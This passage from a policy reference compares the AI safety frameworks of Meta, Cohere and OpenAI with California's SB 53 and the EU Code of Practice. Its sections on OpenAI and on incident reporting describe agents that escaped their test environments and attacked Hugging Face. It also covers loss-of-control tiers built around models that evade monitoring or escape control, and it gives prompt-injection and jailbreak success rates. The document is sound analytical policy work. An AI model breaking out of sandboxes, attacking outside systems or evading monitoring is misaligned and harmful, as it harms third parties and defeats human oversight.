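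These new rules, which OpenAI adopted in response to its incidents, cover the internal risks that version 2 treated briefly, but they are not the rewritten Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. In May, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It used the framework again in November to rate GPT-6 Cyber. Version 2 therefore probably still applies. It details safeguards for High models but not for Critical ones, although OpenAI has released at least two models at the Critical level.

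## Meta and Cohere: frameworks shaped by openness and by business security

OpenAI can monitor Astra's users and ban their accounts because they use the model through OpenAI's service. Meta and Cohere also supply models that run on other people's computers, where the developer can't monitor users or ban them. Meta supplies these models because it wants powerful AI to be widely available, and Cohere does so because its business customers want their data to stay on their own systems.

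Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has long argued that artificial general intelligence should be openly available, according to CDO Magazine's *Meta Unveils AI Framework, Sets Boundaries on Release of High-Risk AI Systems* (2025). The company now describes its aim as bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone". It also argues that outsiders can inspect open models, which should improve risk assessment across the field. Because Meta favors openness, its framework has to identify which models are too dangerous to release openly.

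### Meta's 2025 framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Under the framework, Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of a known biological weapon, and works backwards to threat scenarios, which describe how particular attackers could cause it. Meta then lists the abilities a model would need to contribute to those scenarios, and tests for those abilities.

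Meta defined a model as a critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. A model was a high risk if it gave significant help without making the attack possible, according to IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*. For a high-risk model, Meta promised to limit internal access and hold back the release until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. Meta wrote in version 1.1 that it would "stop development" if it couldn't mitigate a critical risk.

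The word "uniquely" could have made that promise almost meaningless. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* asks whether a model still "uniquely" enables an attack if another model, or a small group of human experts, could enable it too. It also points out that a model reached the threshold only if it had all the abilities a scenario required. A model that solved only the hardest step of making a weapon could therefore stay below it.

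### The framework that replaced it

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the latest found. Its main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, that is, be a material factor in it. A model that solves only the hardest step would probably meet this test.

| Risk level | Response in 2025 | When a model reaches the level now | Response now |
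|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned setting | Develop only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| High | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
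| Moderate or lower | Release | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute | Deploy |

So more models should now trigger the rules, but the response to a critical model is softer. The high level has changed mostly in wording, since the 2025 version also allowed a release once safeguards were good enough. At the critical level, Meta has replaced "stop" with a condition that it interprets itself. Elsewhere in the document, Meta writes that it will continue developing such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. This is clearer than "acceptable levels" and could still amount to a pause.

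Meta's security promise is weaker for critical models than for high-risk ones, even though critical models are more dangerous. The company will restrict access to a critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but it attaches no such qualification to high-risk models.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous", and in other respects it is. Meta added loss of control to its original two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and promised a published report for each frontier release. It also specified who is in charge. The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessments, the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director and approves deployment, and the two of them assign the risk level. According to SiliconANGLE, Zuckerberg wrote in August that Meta's board was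 adopting a structure that would let it define AI safety criteria. This could make deployment decisions less dependent on one executive.

### From threat scenario to pass mark

Meta publishes more of its pass marks than most of the companies in the earlier sections. In cybersecurity, testers begin with simple hacking challenges and give the model ten attempts at each. If it solves at least 75% of any category, they provisionally rate it high and move on to realistic attacks on defended networks and large codebases. This first limit is fairly cautious. A model that solves each challenge on only 13% of single attempts would reach it:

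1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

The example for biological weapons is less demanding. A model with safeguards should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers use common jailbreaks. Meta says it may raise these minimums for more capable models or riskier releases.

Meta's new framework gives a score of at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour as an example of a limit for loss of control. Muse Spark, which Meta announced in April, scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0%. Meta announced the framework and its safety work on Muse Spark in the same post, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the limit before it knew the score.

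Meta's baseline is also inconsistent. The framework covers a danger only if attackers could not already cause that harm without general-purpose AI, which suggests a fixed baseline. But its definition of an uplift study lets the control group use "existing AI models", which could allow the same risk creep as Google's marginal-risk clauses.

### Why Meta can't take back an open model

If Meta discovers a jailbreak in its chatbot, it can add a filter for every user at once, but it can't do this for a model that people have downloaded to their laptops. In August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under a permissive licence. One version is smaller than 17 gigabytes and runs offline. The page for Glimmer's compressed files recorded 136,783 downloads in a month, and deleting it would not remove the copies people already have.

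Even a routine fix to a downloaded model works only if users install it. When Meta found that some early Glimmer files contained a faulty prompt-formatting template, it could only ask people to download the files again. Someone who wants a dangerous model has no reason to install a safer version, and can fine-tune the old one until it stops refusing harmful requests.

The framework handles this mainly through tougher testing before release. When Meta plans to publish a model's weights, staff must train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the limit of its abilities there. They must also assume that attackers will retrain it to get around its safeguards. If Meta later releases the weights of a model it had kept closed, it must update the published report.

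These are sensible rules, but a model must be rated moderate risk or lower whether or not Meta can reverse the release. Staff also test with the tools available at the time. If a better method of fine-tuning appears a year later, Meta can reassess a closed model and restrict it, but it can't withdraw copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

### Muse Spark as a closed model

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* shows the value of keeping a model closed. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the risk high. It then trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. With these safeguards, the model refused 98% of the BioTIER questions. Meta reduced the risk rating to moderate or lower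 and released Muse Spark inside its Meta AI assistant.

This is the framework's clearest effect on a release. Two of the three safeguards work only while Meta runs the model, and fine-tuning could remove the third. If Meta had published the model's weights, it would have had trouble justifying the lower rating.

Meta may soon have to make that case for a successor. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reported in August that Muse Spark 1.2 would also have an open-weight version. Unless that version is weaker in biology and chemistry than the original, Meta will need either safeguards that still work after retraining or a good argument that its earlier rating was too cautious.

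### Muse Glimmer and the delayed Muse agent

Meta made Muse Glimmer by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes Glimmer as a model for agents that run locally. According to Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, it is generally less capable than Muse Spark and therefore falls outside the framework's definition of frontier AI. Meta assessed it anyway and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas.

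Only the chemical and biological rating came from new tests. Glimmer scored roughly the same as other models of its size and lower than Kimi K3, a larger open model, on all six published benchmarks. The gap was small on one test of laboratory procedures, at 80.2% against 81.9%. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible. This conclusion is partly a marginal-risk argument, because it depends on what people can already download.

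Meta inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark's. The inference is reasonable because Glimmer is the weaker model, but Meta had assessed Muse Spark for use inside its own product. The framework calls for cyber tests after fine-tuning when a frontier model is released openly. Meta reports none for Glimmer in the card, and it could skip them because Glimmer did not meet the framework's definition of a frontier model.

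Meta held back the other release, Muse. Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September that the company had delayed it "for several months to focus on safety and security", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026). Reports disagree about what Muse is. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent, while ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls it an advanced model.

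Zuckerberg did not mention a risk level or a failed test. The April report on Muse Spark, the closest published assessment found, contains a plausible reason for delaying an agent. In one prompt injection test, attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark, 2% against GPT-5.4 and 0.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. Meta did not consider this an obstacle to the April launch because most of the attacks it tested required access to user-connected tools, which Meta AI didn't offer. A personal agent that reads email and makes purchases would need that access.

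If that was the reason, the framework probably didn't require the delay. An agent that leaks one person's messages is a serious failure, but not the kind of catastrophe the framework covers. Meta also has a mandatory risk review for launches across the company, and the decision was more likely made there.

Glimmer has a similar weakness. In a different test of prompt injection, 28.4% of attacks on it succeeded. Meta released it and recommended that developers add their own protections, such as asking a person to confirm irreversible actions. Meta therefore seems to have been more cautious with the agent it would run itself than with a model others can build agents on. Legal liability may explain some of this, since Zuckerberg cited it as an incentive for safety in the same post.

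He also used the delay to argue that every AI company can slow down when it needs to: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." That is a fair reply to the claim that a careful company must wait for its competitors. But a company gives up more by pausing the training of its best model than by delaying a product, as Meta did.

### Cohere's framework for business customers

The *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025) begins with the companies that buy Cohere's models. It dates from February 2025, and Cohere's website still presented the first version in early December 2026. Cohere regards a model as fit for business use if it doesn't produce harmful outputs and nobody can breach the systems and data around it.

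Staff rate each harm by its likelihood and severity in a particular business setting. Cohere gives four examples:

| Harm | Business use | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | A writing assistant | Low | Very high |
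| Malware | Generating code | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates the last two as low likelihood because employers usually control how staff use internal tools. It acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. Its method does identify harms that the other frontier frameworks leave to other documents. For example, if a model refuses to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones, Cohere treats this as potential harm to the applicants as well as a fault in the product.

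Most of the controls are for security. Cohere records where training data came from, how staff processed it, where it is stored and who can access it. It vets outside suppliers, including data labelers. Employees get access according to their role and only when they need it, with tighter limits for unreleased weights. Before a major release, an independent firm tries to break into the software package that contains the model. In October 2025, Cohere also announced a commitment to model signing, which lets customers check that nobody has altered a model's files since the developer signed them.

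Cohere has built its privacy principle into the way customers can deploy its models. A bank can run Cohere's model on its own servers or in its own private cloud, where Cohere has no access to the bank's data or computers, so the bank doesn't have to trust a promise that Cohere's staff won't read its files. However, Cohere also can't see whether a bank employee is using the model to write malware. It monitors use and revokes accounts where it has "direct visibility", and expects customers with private deployments to do their own monitoring. Stronger privacy therefore removes a safeguard, much as an open release does, although Cohere still knows who its customer is and has a contract with it.

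### Cohere's case against speculative risks

Cohere (2025) states in its announcement of the framework that it is "not focused on speculative risks". It prefers to focus on dangers that people can already measure or observe, and argues that research on catastrophic risks is immature. Studies of biological weapons, for instance, had looked at access to information but not at the other steps an attacker would need to take, and had not systematically compared language models with the internet.

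The first of those criticisms is still reasonable. Anthropic's later trial with Claude Opus 4 included a group that had only the internet, but it measured written plans, not laboratory work. The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks. Since Cohere wrote the framework, OpenAI's agents have broken into a real company, and OpenAI has rated two models Critical for their hacking ability.

A more basic objection is that a company won't observe a danger it doesn't test for. METR counts Cohere's document among the twelve published frontier safety policies, but Cohere sets no condition for halting development, no rule for elicitation and no fixed schedule of dangerous-capability tests. At Seoul, Cohere had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Instead, it has a "bright line" for launches, under which a new model is acceptable if tests find "no significant regressions" from the previous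 one. The Chief Scientist makes the final decision, under authority delegated by the chief executive.

This rule would catch a model that had become easier to trick, but not one that had become better at designing weapons, because a new ability isn't a regression. Small losses could also add up. If the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by one percentage point with each of ten versions, and Cohere considered one point insignificant, the rate could drop from 95% to 85% without any version breaking the rule.

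Cohere's reliance on employers' controls is also open to question. The company advertises Command A+, which it calls its most powerful model yet, as "available open-source", and people who download it may have no employer monitoring them. Cohere's low estimates for malware and abuse material assume workplace supervision, so they don't apply to people who use the model without it. If the model is well behind those of the leading companies, the added danger may be small, but the framework has no test to establish that.

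### What each company would refuse to do

Suppose Meta and Cohere each develop a model that could help a skilled group design a new pathogen but is otherwise as secure and well behaved as its predecessor. Meta's framework would prevent a release until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and would rule out publishing the weights if fine-tuning could remove those safeguards. If the danger arose during development, Meta would also have to pause development until it judged the risk acceptable. Cohere's rule would allow it to launch the model, because the model is no less secure or well behaved than its predecessor.

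Now suppose the new model is harmless in biology but much more likely than the last one to rank women's CVs below men's. Cohere would have to fix the bias before launch. Meta's framework would allow the release, and any objection would have to be raised in the company's other reviews.

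## California and EU law: frameworks that companies must publish

Meta and Cohere could write such different frameworks because no law specified what a framework had to contain. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and can fine them for breaking it. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and most of them have chosen to do this by following a code of practice that describes a framework in detail. OpenAI has written one public document for both sets of rules, and comparing it with the company's older framework gives a good idea of what the law has changed.

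### Who California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states without a comprehensive federal law in place.

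California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Suppose a start-up with $200 million in revenue trains a model above the computing limit. It must publish a basic report with the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a framework. The Act's fines apply only to large developers, so the start-up couldn't be fined under it for breaking these rules. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, which would have made this company a large developer. According to a California State Assembly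 analysis, raising the threshold was one of several changes lawmakers made to address opposition. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Losing the audits probably matters more, because no outsider now has to check whether a large developer follows its framework.

California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

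- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The item on cyberattacks doesn't apply when a person directs the attack, such as a criminal who uses a model to find flaws in a hospital's network. All the company frameworks that set cyber thresholds cover this kind of help.

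The Act sets a stricter baseline than most companies do. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only from sources other than general-purpose AI models. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one, as it might under a marginal-risk clause.

### What the published framework must contain

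A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. They fall into roughly five groups:

- **Thresholds and safeguards:** how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
- **Outside input:** how it uses recognised standards and third-party assessors.
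- **Security and incidents:** how it protects unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents.
- **Governance:** how it makes sure that staff follow the framework, and when it updates the document.
- **Internal use:** how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

These requirements cover most of the five questions used in this reference to examine each company, but the Act doesn't prescribe the answers. In the imaginary volunteer trial, one company could set its limit at a 10-point rise and another at 40, and both would have described a threshold. If both then launched a model that raised scores by 12 points, only the company with the stricter limit would have broken the law, because its framework prohibited the launch.

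The Act therefore gives companies a reason to write vague or lenient rules. Publication discourages this somewhat, because researchers and journalists can criticise a 40-point limit. But a fine is worse for a company than criticism, and a lawyer reviewing a draft will probably recommend writing "appropriate safeguards" instead of listing specific ones.

A large developer can also change its rules, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It needs no approval and can use the new rules immediately. A company could therefore raise its limit, launch the next day and explain the change three weeks later. Anthropic made a similarly late change before the Act existed, when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first applying it.

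### Reports to the public and to the state

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card counts if it contains this information. The rule makes no exception for previews, so it would forbid a launch like Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which had no model card, if the model was above the computing limit.

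The company may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

The Act also requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including models it hasn't released to customers. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. This protects sensitive information, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a company's public statements against its reports to the state.

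Employees may be the best check on such differences. A frontier developer must not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. A large developer must also let them report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its investigation.

### The legal standing of the EU Code

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way for companies to show compliance with the Act. A company that signs it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that uses its own method. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code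 is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

The EU code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that can spread widely and comes from capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a statement on the website hosting the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed the EU threshold and ask the Commission to update it. Requirements designed for a developer like OpenAI would be a heavy burden on a company well behind the frontier.

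Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others have signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, but the AI Act still applies to it, so it has to show in some other way that it manages the risks of its most capable models.

### What signatories promise

The Code goes much further than California law in specifying how a company must decide whether to proceed with a model. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or probably soon will be, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to withhold or recall the model. The promise covers training as well as release, like the Seoul promise but unlike Google's own framework.

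Companies must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that attackers might get around. A company with a limit of 10 points would find it hard to rely on the volunteer trial's average of 8, because the confidence interval is wide.

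But each company still sets the tiers and decides what is acceptable. It does have to defend those choices to a regulator, the Commission's AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. At least once a year, the company has to review whether the framework is adequate and record any occasions when staff didn't follow it.

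Before each release, the AI Office also gets a Model Report. In it, the company must:

1. justify why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin
2. describe the conditions under which that justification would fail
3. explain how it made the decision, and whether outside evaluators influenced it
4. provide the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
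5. attach the available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers

The samples are useful because a regulator can't tell from a score of 64% on a hacking test whether the model couldn't solve the remaining tasks or the testers' software crashed, and five transcripts might show which. The company has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is due within a month. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that an interim version contains the justification.

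The public gets much less than the AI Office, because signatories promise to publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore have good evidence on a question that readers of the system card can't answer.

#### Security and the people in charge

The Code's security rules require a company to plan for attackers including insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, €1 million and existing cyberattack tools. This level of threat is close to SL3 on RAND's scale. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. The exemption resembles a marginal-risk clause but is easier to defend than most, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a more capable one can be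 downloaded.

The Code is also more specific about who should be in charge. Under one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient, the head of research or product can be responsible for the risks from that work, but a senior manager who runs neither research nor product development must monitor them. A board committee oversees both, and internal auditors report to the board on whether the process works.

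This arrangement would separate roles that Anthropic, for example, combines in its chief executive. But it isn't compulsory, and companies have been unsure what to do instead. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on this part of the Code because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It includes a checklist for companies.

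### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Companies had to follow the AI Act's rules for these models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

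The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical discussions with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says it can use its new powers if discussions aren't sufficient. The AI Office nevertheless used one of those powers, the formal request for information, within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

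ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about agents that had escaped their test environments. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

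Any reporting rule is limited by what companies detect. The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report than one with good monitoring. The AI Office's question about how companies monitor their models may therefore be more useful than its question about the number of incidents.

Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Code's test, however, is whether the risk is acceptable with safeguards in place, whereas OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra describes what the model can do. If regulators treated a high rating as an admission that a model shouldn't be on the market, companies would have a strong incentive to give lower ratings.

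### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It has the same name as Microsoft's framework but a narrower purpose. OpenAI designates the document as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of the longer framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI also continues to use its Preparedness Framework.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
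|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Set OpenAI's own rules for the most serious risks | Explain how OpenAI meets its legal duties |
| Models | New or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold | Models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on training compute |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
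| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, except for manipulation |

The newer document sets a far lower threshold for harm, so it covers an attack that kills 300 people. OpenAI's definition is still slightly narrower than California's, which also counts serious injuries. A chemical leak that killed 10 people and seriously injured 500 would meet California's definition but fall short of OpenAI's death threshold.

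The upper two tiers for cyber and biological risks closely follow the old High and Critical levels, even though the new definition of harm is much lower.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help using known methods | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help for experts | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
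| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Meaningful help for a person with basic training in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | About as good as an expert on long tasks; reliably evades detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human help | Better than the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably detect an escape from human control |

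Suppose a model helps a trained chemist make a known poison that could kill 100 people. Those deaths would count as severe harm under the new definition, but OpenAI might still place the model in Tier 1, which includes "minor uplift" for experts. The thresholds came from a framework for harms involving thousands of deaths, and OpenAI doesn't explain why they also suit an incident with 51 deaths. It may think the old thresholds were cautious enough to cover smaller incidents too.

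#### What the added categories contain

The loss-of-control tiers are the most useful addition, because they set levels for dangers that the Preparedness Framework leaves as research categories. The tiers are based on both a model's skill and its ability to hide what it is doing. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

OpenAI's Tier 2 describes two abilities, evading monitoring and doing long tasks, but doesn't specify how to classify a model that has only one. If a model could reliably evade monitoring but was well below an expert at long tasks, OpenAI could leave it in Tier 1, where it would look less dangerous than it is.

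OpenAI's CBRN category includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but its tiers describe only chemical and biological ones. The company reasonably explains that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, and that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so staff can't fully test models for that knowledge outside a classified setting.

Manipulation is a bigger problem. OpenAI names influence operations and election interference as risks but sets no tiers for them, arguing that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That is plausible, because a model writing a persuasive post behaves much the same whether the user plans to publish it once or under 10,000 false names. But the Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation and doesn't let signatories substitute another criterion. The public document is a summary, so the full version at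 the AI Office may contain these tiers. If it doesn't, OpenAI has departed from the Code on this point and would need to persuade the AI Office that its method still satisfies the AI Act.

The tiers also carry fewer commitments than the High and Critical ratings do. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't list safeguards for each tier or repeat the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels and says it may approve further development when the risk is acceptable.

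#### Security and privacy certificates

OpenAI describes its security programme as "aligned with" four international standards: ISO 27001 for information security management, 27017 for cloud services, 27018 for personal data in public clouds, and 27701 for privacy management. OpenAI also undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months.

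Following these standards is better evidence than a promise to "respect privacy", but OpenAI itself makes the claim that it is aligned with them, and the document mentions certification only for ISO 27001. The standards also address ordinary problems at a technology company, such as who may open a customer database. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI reviews its employees' access every quarter without learning whether a model can break out of a test environment. The standards therefore support OpenAI's claims about customer data more than its claims about loss of control.

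### What a company gains by keeping two documents

OpenAI's explanation is that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law, use other definitions and change as the science develops. In its announcement, OpenAI says the newer document applies "relevant parts" of that approach to specific legal duties. This explanation has some merit, since keeping the Preparedness Framework voluntary may allow it to stay strict. If breaking any of its promises could lead to a fine, OpenAI's lawyers would probably want to remove the most demanding ones, including the promise to halt development.

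OpenAI's strictest promises are in its Preparedness Framework, which is harder to enforce than its Frontier Governance Framework. California can fine a company for failing to follow "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework, which does not include the promise to halt. The legal team also oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, while safety staff have more influence over the Preparedness Framework.

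The two documents may not be as separate as OpenAI would like, though. California defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description well. The Frontier Governance Framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves deployments, so a court might decide that at least this appendix is binding. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies whichever document contains them.

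Anthropic had made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. Two months later, it rewrote that policy and made its pledge to pause depend on competitors. California's rules on changing a framework probably didn't apply because the pledge was in the voluntary document, but Anthropic published its reasons anyway.

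### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face attack

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good test of both sets of rules because it was serious and well documented. Their reporting duties differ more than one might expect.

| Type of incident | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 15 days, if it meets the state's definition of a critical safety incident | Within 2 days |
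| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Same | Within 5 days |
| Death | Same | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | Same | Within 15 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident | Within 24 hours | No separate deadline |

Under the Code, a cyberattack on another company is reportable even if nobody is hurt. California's definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a cyberattack on one technology company would be unlikely to qualify.

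The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in tests designed to produce such deception. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test, but OpenAI had not designed it to find out whether they would attack a real company. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' methods were deceptive and whether the deception was aimed at OpenAI. California might therefore have had no right to a report on one of the year's most serious incidents, while the EU expected one within five days.

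#### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

Companies have other duties besides reporting. In the Frontier Governance Framework, published two months before the attack, OpenAI wrote that model execution was "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models ran in isolated environments with limited access to outside networks. The agents then reached Hugging Face. This proves that the control failed, but not that OpenAI didn't apply it, because a model can find a way through network restrictions that are in place.

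OpenAI's claim that its environments were "continuously monitored" looks more vulnerable. In August, the company disclosed that it had not been monitoring every run in which a model used tools, and a prosecutor could cite that disclosure against the claim. OpenAI could answer that the claim was about intruders and unusual network activity, and the sentence is vague enough to allow that reading. The Act also provides a defence for misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

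The lack of detail in OpenAI's framework makes it less useful to readers, but it also protects the company in court. If OpenAI had promised to monitor every training run that used tools, the August disclosure would have been close to an admission that it had broken that promise.

Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a "loss of control", a phrase that has a narrower meaning in SB 53's reporting rules than in ordinary speech. Even if a court treated each of the 80 incidents in the lawsuit as one violation of SB 53, the fines could not exceed $80 million. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine would be €600 million, and the Commission could also take the model off the market.

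A $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major release, so a company that considered only money might choose to violate its framework. California's law probably works more through embarrassment, employees' reports, and published promises that investors and courts can use as evidence than through fines.

### New York, the White House and the companies' proposals

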